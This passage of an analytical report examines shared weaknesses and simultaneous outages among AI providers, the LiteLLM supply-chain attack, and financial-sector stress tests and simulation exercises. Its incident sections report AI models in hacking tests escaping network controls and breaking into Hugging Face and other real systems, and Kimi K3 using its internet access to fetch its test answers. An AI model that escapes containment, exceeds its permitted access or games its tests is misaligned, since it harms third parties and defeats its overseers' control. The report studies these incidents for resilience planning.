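| GPU partitions | Nvidia's GH200 | Before publication in October 2026 | Nvidia did not consider the leak a security issue |

The fastest known fixes for Whisper Leak took about two months and the slowest about four. For ShadowMQ, eight months passed between the first fix and the last, and each published fix gave attackers a hint about what to look for in the other programs.

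The dates for software are when a fix became available. An API provider can protect all its customers by changing its own service, as OpenAI did when it corrected its shared cache, but every company that runs vLLM on its own machines has to install the new version. The audits don't record when those companies installed it, although those dates would be more useful than the release dates to a tester who wants to know how long several services would be vulnerable together.

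Disagreement about responsibility can prevent a fix. Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that the leak was coarse and that customers who don't trust one another don't share NVLink, the company's high-speed connection between chips. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't require customers to share NVLink. Each cloud provider that relies on the partitions has to decide whom to believe.

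The researchers mostly looked for one flaw at a time, but an attacker could combine several, perhaps by stealing a password through a gateway and then using a container flaw to reach other customers. Most of the flaws exposed data or gave an attacker access, and the researchers didn't go on to disrupt the services. The audits are therefore evidence that systems share weaknesses, but not that they fail together. An attacker would have had to exploit each copy of the ShadowMQ code separately, whereas one attack on a busy gateway could reach all its customers.

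There is also little evidence about how the providers' staff would cope with a real attack. In the disclosures, researchers described the flaw privately and often allowed time for a repair. Gu and colleagues gave providers 60 days, and McDonald and Bar Or waited about five months before they published. In an attack, staff would first have to notice the problem and find its cause, possibly without knowing that their competitors had it too.

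## Incidents that reached several AI developers at once

Outages and real intrusions test several companies without warning. Unlike an audit, they show which services stop, how long repairs take and where customers go in the meantime. But nobody chooses the participants or sets up measurements beforehand, so most of the evidence comes from status pages, news reports and the companies' own accounts.

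The table lists the main outages that involved AI services.

| Date | Shared component | AI services affected | Duration | Common cause established? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2024 | None identified | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity | About 3 hours for ChatGPT | No |
| 20 October 2025 | Amazon's Northern Virginia cloud region | Perplexity | 14.5 hours | Yes |
| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare's network | ChatGPT, reportedly Claude | About 3 hours for most traffic | Yes |
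| 3 September 2026 | Possibly a computing centre in Memphis | Grok, Claude, ChatGPT | Grok 3.5 hours, Claude 3, ChatGPT about 2 | No |

### Amazon and Cloudflare

The October 2025 outage began with DynamoDB, a database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). A hidden defect in the automated system that updates DynamoDB's network addresses left other programs unable to find the database, according to InfoQ (2025). Several other AWS services rely on DynamoDB, so customers who had never used the database also had trouble, for example when they tried to start new servers.

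The database errors lasted just under three hours, until 2:40 am Pacific time, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Almost three hours after they ended, the systems that spread traffic across servers began to have connection errors, which continued until the afternoon. The whole event lasted five times as long as the database errors that began it. A stress test that covered only a three-hour loss of the database would have badly underestimated the disruption to firms.

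Perplexity, an AI search company, went offline that day, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, blamed AWS. This is good evidence that a failure in a cloud region can take an AI service offline, but one company's outage doesn't show whether its competitors would go offline at the same time.

Outside measurements support Cloudflare's account of the oversized file that disrupted its network a month later. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) reports errors in how servers processed requests but no sign of lost network connections. The failure also took down Downdetector, a website where people report outages, according to The Verge Today's *Cloudflare outage postmortem*, which would have removed one of the usual ways to check whether Claude had failed along with ChatGPT. Testers therefore need monitoring tools that don't depend on the component being disrupted.

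### Three chatbots on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT were all down at once. Outages of a single chatbot are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three to fail together. Anthropic reported errors at 6:23 am Pacific time, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Grok, made by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), failed at about 6:30, and OpenAI said its problem began at about 7:43.

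SpaceXAI blamed Grok's disruption on an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic is a likely candidate because it rents the whole of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 GPUs, mainly to serve Claude's paying customers, as Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains. Claude's users saw "overloaded" errors that morning, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), and a sudden loss of computing power could cause such errors.

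Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem but did not say where it was. The Memphis explanation also has a difficulty. If Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs on other machines, so a single fault would have had to disable something both sets of machines need, such as a power supply or a network connection. SpaceXAI did not say what had failed.

The coding tool Cursor also had trouble, so offering models from several developers did not fully protect it. It blamed the failures of Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

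ChatGPT's outage is harder to explain. AWS, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which it fixed at about 8:17, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). As of 4 September, no public information had confirmed a cause common to all three companies.

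Some users of the social network X suggested that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The companies' timings fit this explanation, since ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the other two. Downdetector's figures fit it less well, because complaints about all the services rose within roughly the same half hour. OpenAI also fixed the routing error while Claude and Grok were still down and their users had just as much reason to switch. But ChatGPT then had a second period of errors, and extra traffic might have contributed to it.

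### Whether ChatGPT's users overloaded its rivals

On 4 June 2024, Claude and Perplexity failed soon after ChatGPT, and DailyAI (2024) speculated that ChatGPT's users had overloaded the other two services. This could happen, since a provider running close to capacity cannot absorb a failed rival's customers. DailyAI's evidence was a 60% jump in searches for ChatGPT alternatives. Those searches don't show that anyone switched, and because the starting number of searches is unknown, the increase could represent very few people.

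The error messages are also weak evidence of what caused the outages. Claude's website showed a message about a problem displaying the page, while Perplexity's showed one about being over capacity, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Perplexity's message seems to support the overload theory, but a site may show a capacity message when something else has gone wrong. Visitors to ChatGPT that day also saw a message that the service was at capacity, and OpenAI later traced the outage to a database that its own connection software had swamped with traffic.

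The timing gives some reason to doubt the theory. Claude was back by 9:10 am Pacific time, almost an hour before ChatGPT, while ChatGPT's users still needed a substitute. However, Anthropic might have restored service by adding servers or turning some visitors away. ChatGPT had also been down for more than four hours during the night, apparently without causing outages at rival services, but far fewer Americans would have been awake to switch.

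Overload from users switching services is a reasonable guess about why Claude and Perplexity failed in June 2024, but nobody has confirmed it. Nobody appears to have published the number of requests each service received per minute before it failed, which would settle the question. A joint test could measure such overload directly if the participating developers agreed to record their traffic.

### The LiteLLM compromise

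LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program call models from many developers through one interface. On 24 March 2026, the hacking group TeamPCP published two versions that contained malicious code. The code stole passwords and access keys, including those for cloud services, from computers where these versions were installed, according to CipherWatch's *TeamPCP Backdoors LiteLLM on PyPI* (2026). A company that uses LiteLLM to switch between developers may keep its keys for all of them in one place, so a single theft could expose the keys for both its main supplier and its backup.

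The attackers reached LiteLLM through another shared component, a security scanner called Trivy that LiteLLM's maintainers used. TeamPCP had tampered with Trivy five days earlier, which gave the group the credentials it needed to publish under LiteLLM's name, according to Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the same campaign through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and through tools from the security firm Checkmarx. Malicious versions of another Python package, telnyx, appeared three days after the LiteLLM compromise.

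Sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. CipherWatch gives about 40 minutes and Red Sky Alliance about three hours. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that TeamPCP published the first version at 10:39 UTC and that researchers at the company FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48. If that discovery led to the removal, 40 minutes is too short.

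The difference between 40 minutes and three hours matters because LiteLLM is so popular. At 3.4 million downloads a day, it would get about 94,000 downloads in the shorter period and 425,000 in the longer one. Both figures are upper limits on the number of infected machines, since many programs request a particular older version and automated systems download the same package repeatedly. FutureSearch noticed the attack only because a mistake in the malicious code crashed a computer, so more careful attackers might have gone undetected for longer.

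Removing the package did not end the danger, because the attackers could still use what they had stolen. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, the security firm Sonatype advised anyone who had installed the package to replace every exposed password and key and, in many cases, to rebuild the affected systems. Unlike an outage, which ends when service returns, such a theft may leave a company at risk until it has found and replaced every stolen key.

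The clearest link to a frontier developer is through Mercor, a data supplier that recruits specialists to help train AI models. Its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to a brief, second-hand account by Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), the attackers got into Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, and Meta suspended its projects with Mercor after the company disclosed the breach. This kind of dependency is serious because a supplier that works for competing developers may hold confidential material from all of them, so an intruder could steal from several without attacking any of them directly.

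It isn't clear whether the malicious code ran inside any frontier developer's own systems. The compromise is strong evidence that one attacker can reach many companies through a shared package, but it is not evidence that their AI services would fail together.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing how well several of its models could hack. The models, which were running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets for much of the industry. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

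Only one developer's models were responsible for the break-in, but many developers depend on Hugging Face. An intruder who altered a popular model or dataset there could in principle reach all of its users, though the break-in alone doesn't show that this happened. The incident shows that one developer's safety test can endanger a component that its competitors use. A joint test would need strict rules to avoid doing the same.

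The public record is unusually full. OpenAI published a 37-page report in August, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published another 91 pages. OpenAI (2026) reports that it also brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models did.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. The independent review therefore did not cover most of the period in which OpenAI could have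 prevented the attack. OpenAI disclosed these failures itself, which makes its account more credible, but outsiders have to rely on that account for much of what happened before July.

### Which breaches involved Irregular

Other developers' models also went beyond the limits of their tests that year. Several of these cases involved Irregular, the testing firm that had left its machines connected to the internet by mistake.

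| Incident | What went wrong | Irregular's test? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet | No |
| OpenAI, separate incident | Mistaken internet access | Yes |
| Anthropic, three incidents | Mistaken internet access | Yes |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Mistaken internet access | Yes |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | The list of permitted websites was too broad | Not reported |

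Some accounts confuse these cases. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* treats the Hugging Face breach as the first in a series involving Irregular. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI says its incident with Irregular and another involving the UK AI Security Institute were both separate from that breach. The blogger onyxdigital counts five incidents linked to Irregular at three developers, which matches the table.

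ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* warns against treating all the cases as one repeated failure, because the controls failed in different ways. Kimi K3, for example, used its access to fetch the answers to its test from GitHub. A better set-up at Irregular probably would have prevented the five incidents in Irregular's own tests, but it would not have stopped Kimi K3 or protected Hugging Face. Those five incidents are therefore the best evidence that a testing supplier can be a shared weakness.

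The internet connection and the models' use of it both contributed to the incidents. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise, according to BTW Media's *Anthropic says Claude models breached three organisations during cyber tests*. Models from two other developers did something similar. If developers fix only the connection, their models may make the same mistake the next time a test environment is not fully isolated.

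Anthropic found three incidents in about 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000. That rate could understate how often a model that mistakenly had internet access went on to break into something, because the total would include any runs in which the model had no internet access or no reason to look for another target.

Anthropic found its incidents only because it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar one. A developer that has not searched its own records could have had the same problem without knowing it, so its absence from the table is not evidence that its tests were secure. It is also unclear how many of Irregular's other clients had tests with the same fault but no breach.

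The companies describe the fault in ways that suit them. Meta blamed a configuration error by the testing firm, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding with its partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Irregular told Semafor that no issues remained open and that no model had made a "sandbox escape", meaning that none had broken out of a properly closed test environment. The three companies agree that the models had internet access, the most important fact for a joint test, but they leave open who should have checked the connection before the tests began.

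### How many overlaps are coincidences

AI services fail so often that some of their outages will overlap by chance. Anthropic reported 55 incidents in February 2026, according to IsDown's *AI systems status report February 2026*. They lasted about 282 hours in total, in a month of 672 hours. If ChatGPT had failed at a random moment that month, there would have been up to a 42% chance that Anthropic already had an incident open. Most of Anthropic's incidents were minor, so overlaps between major outages would be much rarer.

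Chance overlaps between unrelated outages are becoming more common. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports that days of serious disruption on AI platforms rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, based on complaints to Downdetector. If two unrelated services each fail eight times as often, the number of chance overlaps between them rises 64-fold. Some of the rise in complaints may reflect more users.

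To calculate a joint failure ratio, researchers need to know how often each service fails alone. Suppose ChatGPT and Claude each have major outages on 10 days in a year, two of which they share. By chance, they would share about 0.27 days, so the ratio of actual to expected shared days is roughly seven. If each had outages on 50 days, they would share almost seven by chance, and two would be fewer than expected. News reports are a poor source because journalists pay more attention when several chatbots fail together and are likely to miss joint failures that last only a few minutes.

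Accidents sometimes provide a comparison group, as the two versions of Cloudflare's software did. The September 2026 outage may provide another, because some Claude models recovered sooner than others. If Anthropic published which models it was running in Memphis, outsiders could check whether those models failed more often or for longer than the others.

Companies often leave out the details needed for such a comparison. During another outage, OpenAI said it was working on a solution with a "downstream infrastructure provider" but did not immediately name it, according to BTW Media. A customer who wanted to switch to Claude that day could not tell from the announcement whether Anthropic used the same provider.

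## Financial stress tests built on one common scenario

In a stress test, financial regulators ask many firms to plan their responses to one common scenario. An outage shows how companies behave under pressure, but a stress test lets regulators choose the timing and ask firms beforehand what they would do. The Bank of England has completed two such tests on cyber attacks, in 2022 and 2024. It is now running one on the failure of cloud providers and other suppliers, and plans to include frontier AI in its 2027 test.

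Central banks are concerned about computer failures because these can start a financial crisis or worsen an existing one (Bank of England, 2024). They therefore test for harm to the whole financial system as well as to the firms in it.

### How a test works

A test has five steps:

1. The regulator chooses a service that the economy depends on, such as retail payments.
2. It sets an impact tolerance for disruption to that service.
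3. It writes a scenario that is severe but plausible.
4. Each firm estimates how the scenario would affect it and describes how it would respond.
5. The regulator compares the answers and looks for responses that would protect one firm but harm the system if every firm chose them.

In March 2021, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, set a tolerance for payments: the system should be able to make them by the end of the day they are due. Firms also set tolerances for their own services. Setting one is difficult for the companies that run payment and settlement systems, because much of the harm from an outage falls on their customers. In PYMNTS's *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience*, a Bank official urges these companies to consult their users more when they set a tolerance.

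If a scenario is too mild, the usual backups will work and the firms will learn little. Mackinnon and Benjamin (2025), in *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, list ways to make a scenario harder. The disruption can last longer, begin just before markets close or coincide with unrelated bad news. The organisers may also have to assume that the first backup fails.

### Corrupted payments in 2022

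*Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes a voluntary desktop exercise with no pass mark. In the scenario, an attacker helped by a malicious insider changed payee details at two firms at once to redirect retail payments. The firms discovered the attack outside business hours. The Bank of England let participants adapt the scenario to their own systems as long as they kept it equally severe.

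Corrupted data can do more harm than an outage. Money stays where it is while a payment system is down, but a system that keeps running with altered records can send money to thieves, and a firm that restarts too soon may repeat the error.

Several findings concerned what firms would need from one another. To restart, they would need clean data, probably from the companies that run the payment systems, and both sides would have to prepare for the transfer. Firms could send some payments through another system, but Breeden and Mackinnon warned them to consider whether it had enough capacity. They also wanted the industry to agree in advance who could take decisions when its committees were too slow, and to coordinate better at night and at weekends. If payments still failed, banks could keep the public's confidence by offering emergency cash or larger overdrafts, preferably on common terms.

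The test also led the FPC to change its own tolerance. Since March 2023 the tolerance has allowed for cases in which rushing to meet the deadline would do more harm than missing it, and cases in which a firm cannot recover until another organisation, such as the operator of a payment system, has done so. A strict deadline would have rewarded a bank for sending corrupted payments on time. The FPC still expects firms to prepare for a missed deadline and limit the damage, though a critic could say that it relaxed the standard after seeing that firms might not meet it.

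### A settlement attack in 2024

The 2024 test concerned settlement, the stage at which the buyer of a bond or share receives it and the seller receives the money. Participants modelled three versions of an attack that corrupted settlement data. Providers of settlement services took part, along with banks, insurers and building societies, which modelled the disruption as customers of those services.

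Participants were good at modelling the scenario and at restoring their own services. However, Mackinnon and Benjamin report that most lacked a mature understanding of the FPC's tolerance or of how the disruption could cause wider financial instability.

Some participants chose to process no transactions during the disruption, although a workaround for the most important ones could have kept key markets open. They said that processing a few transactions would make it harder to reconcile the records later, which could delay the return to normal. Some also thought that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s rules on treating customers fairly stopped them from prioritising some customers. The FCA replied that a firm that rigidly processed payments in order was more likely to break those rules, which removed an obstacle that a penetration test would not have found.

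The test found a similar problem with borrowing. Suppose a pension fund sells £100 million of bonds and plans to spend the money that afternoon. If settlement fails, the fund must borrow the money or sell something else, and if many funds sell at once, prices fall. The settlement providers in the test could lend to their customers, but they did not know enough about the customers' finances to be sure of meeting demand in a longer disruption. A provider with £5 billion to lend could easily lend £500 million to one customer, but if 20 customers each needed that much at once, it could help only ten. Bank capital, which ordinary stress tests measure, would not solve this problem because it absorbs losses and does not make delayed payments arrive.

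In 2023, Breeden and Mackinnon urged firms to identify their most critical payments, so it is disappointing that some participants in the next test processed nothing. This doesn't show that firms ignored the advice, because the two tests covered different services and perhaps different firms.

### When many banks disconnect

A bank that learns of an attack on a settlement system, or on another bank that uses it, has to decide whether to disconnect. If it stays connected, it risks letting in the attacker or corrupted data. Disconnecting protects the bank and may protect others, but the bank can no longer process transactions through the system.

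Suppose ten banks pay one another through one system, which makes 45 pairs of banks. If only the bank under attack disconnects, 36 pairs, or 80%, can still pay each other. If four more banks disconnect as a precaution, only ten pairs, or 22%, remain. Each of the four gives up its links with eight other banks, which may seem reasonable to that bank, but together they remove 26 of the 36 working pairs, even though the attacker reached only one bank.

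Disconnecting can also defeat a bank's own plans. Manual processing may need a working connection, so technology staff could cut a link that business staff were relying on. Mackinnon and Benjamin advise the two groups to plan together and find out whether the bank could keep a reduced connection. A bank might, for example, block traffic in one direction or pause some of the data. A reduced connection still carries some risk, and the bank needs to decide before an attack begins how much it will accept.

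Reconnecting may take much longer than disconnecting, because banks want an outside specialist to confirm that it is safe. Participants acknowledged that this might exceed their own tolerances and the FPC's. A bank that disconnects at midday may therefore be unable to meet the end-of-day deadline. If many banks disconnected at once, they would probably also compete for the same few specialists, causing a delay that no bank would discover by planning on its own. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), in which British financial firms and authorities work together, is trying to define a standard process for reconnecting.

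AI companies could face the same problem. If an intruder altered one model on Hugging Face, every company that downloads models from the site might sensibly block the whole site. Services that needed other, unaltered files from it would then stop too.

### The European test of 109 banks

The European Central Bank ran its first cyber stress test on 109 banks in 2024. In the scenario, all preventive measures had failed and an attack had severely damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. The ECB assessed 28 of the banks in more depth and found "room for improvement", according to Finextra's *ECB cyber security test reveals room for improvement*.

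The ECB wanted to know how well individual banks would respond and recover. A common scenario lets supervisors compare many banks on the same terms. The ECB's scenario damaged each bank's own databases, whereas the Bank of England's 2024 scenario disrupted a service that participants shared. The British design is better suited to finding conflicts between firms' plans, even if it includes fewer firms.

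Both central banks assumed the attack had succeeded. This gives firms a reason to examine their recovery plans instead of arguing that their defences would hold, but it means the results cannot be used to estimate how likely such an attack is.

### Cloud failure in 2026 and frontier AI in 2027

The Bank of England launched its current test in April 2026. Its scenario is the disruption of a cloud provider and other outside suppliers, in line with an industry simulation held that October. According to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page, the findings are due in summer 2027. The Bank now invites all systemically important firms to take part in rotation, though they may decline. It also plans to bring in organisations it doesn't regulate as observers and advisers, a role that might suit cloud companies or AI developers.

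Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that by November 2026 the Bank had cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to rely on a single provider of critical software. The 2026 test could show how far firms can follow this advice, and whether many of them would switch to the same alternative provider.

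The Bank announced in the same month that its 2027 test would include a frontier AI scenario. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the test will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. The scenario appears to focus on attackers who use advanced AI. It is less clear whether it will also include the failure of an AI service that several banks rely on, from which AI developers would learn more about their own joint failures.

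The slow pace of these tests is a weakness for testing AI. The Bank published its findings from the 2022 test in March 2023 and from the 2024 test in July 2025. The current test will take more than a year from launch to findings. At that rate, firms may not see the results of the 2027 test until 2028.

### Three scenarios for AI and cyber attacks

The Bank of England has not published the 2027 scenario, but its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* suggests what the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) is worried about. The report describes three ways frontier AI could affect cyber attacks on finance, depending on how fast the technology improves, how soon attackers get it and how quickly firms adapt.

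| | Best case | Middle case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | AI's hacking abilities do not improve or spread rapidly | AI improves but cannot reliably attack well-defended targets without human help | AI improves rapidly and attackers soon get it through leaks or open models |
| Defenders | Firms fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them at scale | Large firms adapt, but resilience is uneven elsewhere | Firms fall behind, and known but unfixed flaws pile up |
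| Main danger | Constant patching causes outages, and firms come to rely on a few AI companies | Trouble at a shared supplier disrupts several firms | Attackers exploit similar flaws at several firms at once |

In all three cases, firms have to patch their software much more often, and a patch can itself cause an outage. The Bank notes that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its usual number. If one patch in 1,000 caused an outage, a bank that went from 50 patches a month to 1,000 would go from one outage every 20 months to one a month. If many firms hurried to install the same faulty patch, they could fail together without any attack, much as Cloudflare's customers did when Cloudflare's own engineers caused the fault.

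The middle case is the most relevant to shared components, because several firms can fail together even if the largest have strengthened their own defences. The cause might be an attack on a small supplier or trouble in another industry, such as telecoms. A supplier's precautionary shutdown would raise the disconnection problem again, except that one company would decide for all its customers.

The Bank completed this analysis on 26 June 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It cautioned that government tests of AI hacking had included no active defenders, and so did not show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets. The breach showed that models could break into a real company. One breach doesn't show that they can do so reliably, but it leaves less reason to assume the best case.

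The Bank expects future tests to give more weight to disruption that affects many firms at once or spreads through technology suppliers. It is also considering whether the most important services need stronger ways to recover, such as rebuilding their systems from scratch in isolation or using a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service. If several banks relied on the same facility, it would be another shared component to test.

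### The dispute over AI stress tests

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority conduct "AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. Such a shock might begin if trading agents all responded to bad news by selling.

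Breeden rejected the criticism in April, though she agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable. She wrote that the Bank was studying scenarios for AI investment and adoption, and was working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. It was also working with foreign counterparts on simulations of AI trading agents. One such project, Logos, has language models manage portfolios in a simulated market to test whether the models behave alike.

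Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) called this work testing, but much of it was research by the Bank and its partners. The Committee wanted to make firms readier, and it had the better argument on this point, because a study by central bank economists doesn't prepare a bank for the scenario they studied. Breeden also expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", which is a reason to start early, since a test takes more than a year.

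The Bank had a reasonable case for not starting with a market-wide test. Evidence in April suggested that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that would threaten the system, so many of them would have had little experience to base their estimates on. A CMORG taskforce had also already published two scenarios of AI-assisted cyber attacks for firms to use in their own tests.

The 2027 test will partly meet the Committee's demand, because firms will have to work through an AI scenario themselves. But the test covers cyber attacks and disrupted services, while the Committee had asked about market shocks. The Bank tests for those separately, through its system-wide exploratory scenario, which examines how a shock spreads between banks, investors and markets. The current exercise, on private markets, includes a fall in the value of AI companies as part of a deep recession. Claims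 Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that AI is one option for the next exercise, but that the Bank had made no decision by October.

### The limits of firms' own estimates

A regulator can use a stress test to examine disruptions that it could never safely cause, such as a day on which no trades settle. It can also find conflicts between plans that are sensible on their own, as it did with disconnection. The regulator doesn't need access to a firm's computers for either purpose, which may make rival companies more willing to take part.

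The answers are only as accurate as each firm's knowledge of itself. A bank may report that it can process payments by hand within four hours without ever having tried, and some participants in the 2024 test had not tested all the workarounds available to them. Letting firms adapt the scenario makes the estimates more realistic for each firm but harder to compare.

The method also does not find technical flaws. The Bank did not base its 2022 scenario on intelligence about real weaknesses, and it did not examine how firms would prevent or detect the attack. A bank could therefore respond well in the exercise and still have a weakness that an intruder could find quickly. A test of banks' responses cannot find faults in the AI models they use, which need separate tests. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called in November for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing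 new models before and after release.

Outsiders can't use the published results to calculate how often firms would fail together. Mackinnon and Benjamin write that "some" participants stopped all processing and that "most" misunderstood the tolerance, but they give no numbers. Confidentiality probably makes firms more candid, and in July 2025 the Bank allowed participants to share their experiences if they wished. Even full results would describe only a few versions of one scenario, far too few to estimate a joint failure ratio.

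Firms also know that their regulator will read their answers. A bank may say in a workshop that it would stay connected for the good of the system, then disconnect within minutes of a real attack.

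## Simulation exercises in finance, energy, defence and AI

Simulation exercises are better than written estimates at showing who talks to whom, who has the authority to act and how long it all takes. A bank's planners may have weeks to work out how the bank would respond to an attack in a stress test, while a manager in a simulation exercise may have ten minutes and be unable to reach the colleague whose approval she needs.

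### How an exercise runs

Planners first decide what they want to learn. They then write a storyline and divide it into messages, called injects, each with a time and a recipient. One inject might be a monitoring alert and another a call from an angry customer. On the day, a control group sends the injects and plays everyone who isn't taking part, so a participant who rings the police reaches a controller. If the teams cope too easily, the controllers can add a problem. Observers record what each team decided, when, and what it knew at the time. Afterwards the organisers discuss the day with the participants and write a report with recommendations.

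Suppose three AI developers rehearse a fault in a cloud service they all use. At 9:00 the control group sends each of them an alert about failed requests. Developer A traces the fault to the cloud service by 9:30, but its lawyers don't let it tell the others until 11:00. Developer B spends the morning checking its own recent software changes and finds the cause at 10:50. The observers' notes would show that B spent 80 minutes looking for a cause that A had already found, which neither company could have learned from its own records.

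A discussion exercise, or tabletop, is cheap, and rivals can take part without giving anyone access to their computers, but participants can say they would restore from backup without showing that they could. In an exercise on replica systems, often called a cyber range, technicians have to carry out the restoration while a red team attacks them. They may discover that it takes nine hours, or that the backup is faulty. However, a replica contains only what its builders knew to copy. If nobody knew that a service depended on Cloudflare, the replica would keep working when Cloudflare failed.

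Many large exercises fall between the two. Staff respond in real time, using their normal procedures, to events that happen only in the injects.

### Britain's SIMEX exercises

British banks and authorities have rehearsed their responses to cyber attacks together for more than a decade. Waking Shark II, an exercise held in London in November 2013, lasted five and a half hours and tested how well banks communicated with the authorities and each other. According to Carrier Management (2013), the scenario included an attack by a fictional foreign government and a flood of traffic that made services unavailable. The official report recommended that the industry choose a single body to manage communications across the sector during an incident.

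The current series is called SIMEX. CMORG, the joint group of firms and authorities, organises it.

| Year | Scenario | Firms taking part |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A severe cyber attack, then a long outage at a major bank | 29 |
| 2022 | A major operational disruption | 50 |
| 2024 | An infrastructure failure that forces the whole sector to shut down and restart | – |
| 2026 | Disruption of a global cloud provider | – |

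The 2018 figure comes from Data Protection Report's *Bank of England cyber resilience exercise* (2019) and includes companies that run payment and settlement systems. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 22* (2022) gives the figure for 2022, when the exercise lasted two days.

Participants in the 2018 exercise spent 9 November responding to the attack in real time, and later completed a "slow time" activity about a long outage at one of the world's most important banks, according to the Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise* (2019). A one-day exercise would miss problems that build up slowly, such as exhausted staff and a growing backlog of payments. It may also end too early to reveal faults that appear during recovery, like the connection errors that began almost three hours after Amazon's database was working again in October 2025.

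The live day was also a rehearsal for the Cross Market Business Continuity Group. According to Markets Media's *Bank of England sector resilience exercise* (2019), the Bank chairs this group of executives and, with the regulators and the Treasury, uses it to deal with firms during a major disruption. A rehearsal forces such a group to settle practical questions, such as who can call a meeting on a Friday night and what rivals may tell one another there. An agreement to share information, like the one between members of the Frontier Model Forum, doesn't settle these questions by itself.

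In most exercises, participants can assume that other organisations' systems still work. The 2024 scenario removed that assumption by requiring a total shutdown and restart, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24 testing the UK financial sector resilience* (2024). The order of a restart matters because a bank may need clean data from a payment system whose operator is waiting for the banks. The scenario began with an infrastructure failure, but a more mundane event can start the same kind of crisis. In a 2025 speech, *A systemic risk perspective on operational resilience*, Oakes, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that badly managed changes to obscure back-office systems can have serious effects. Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 began with a change to database permissions.

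Business Quarter reports that the October 2026 exercise examined the consequences of disruption to a global cloud provider. This makes it the exercise most relevant to AI developers, many of whom rent computing from the same few cloud companies. It is presumably the one that the Bank of England calls SIMEX26 and has aligned with its current stress test. If so, the Bank will be able to check some firms' written estimates against their behaviour in the exercise. For example, a bank might estimate that it could move a service to another provider in four hours, but observers might record that its managers took five hours just to approve the move.

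### Rehearsing the loss of a shared supplier

The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a US trade body, has run a similar series, Quantum Dawn, since 2011. Quantum Dawn VII simulated a loss of data at a supplier that firms around the world used to trade US government bonds and short-term loans secured on those bonds. SIFMA's *Testing, Testing* notes that the supplier's service ran in the cloud. Participants came from more than 20 countries, and the organisers polled them as the scenario unfolded, according to Protiviti's *SIFMA's Quantum Dawn VII After Action Report*.

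Polls like these can reveal that many firms plan to move to the same substitute, but a firm answering a poll doesn't have to make the move.

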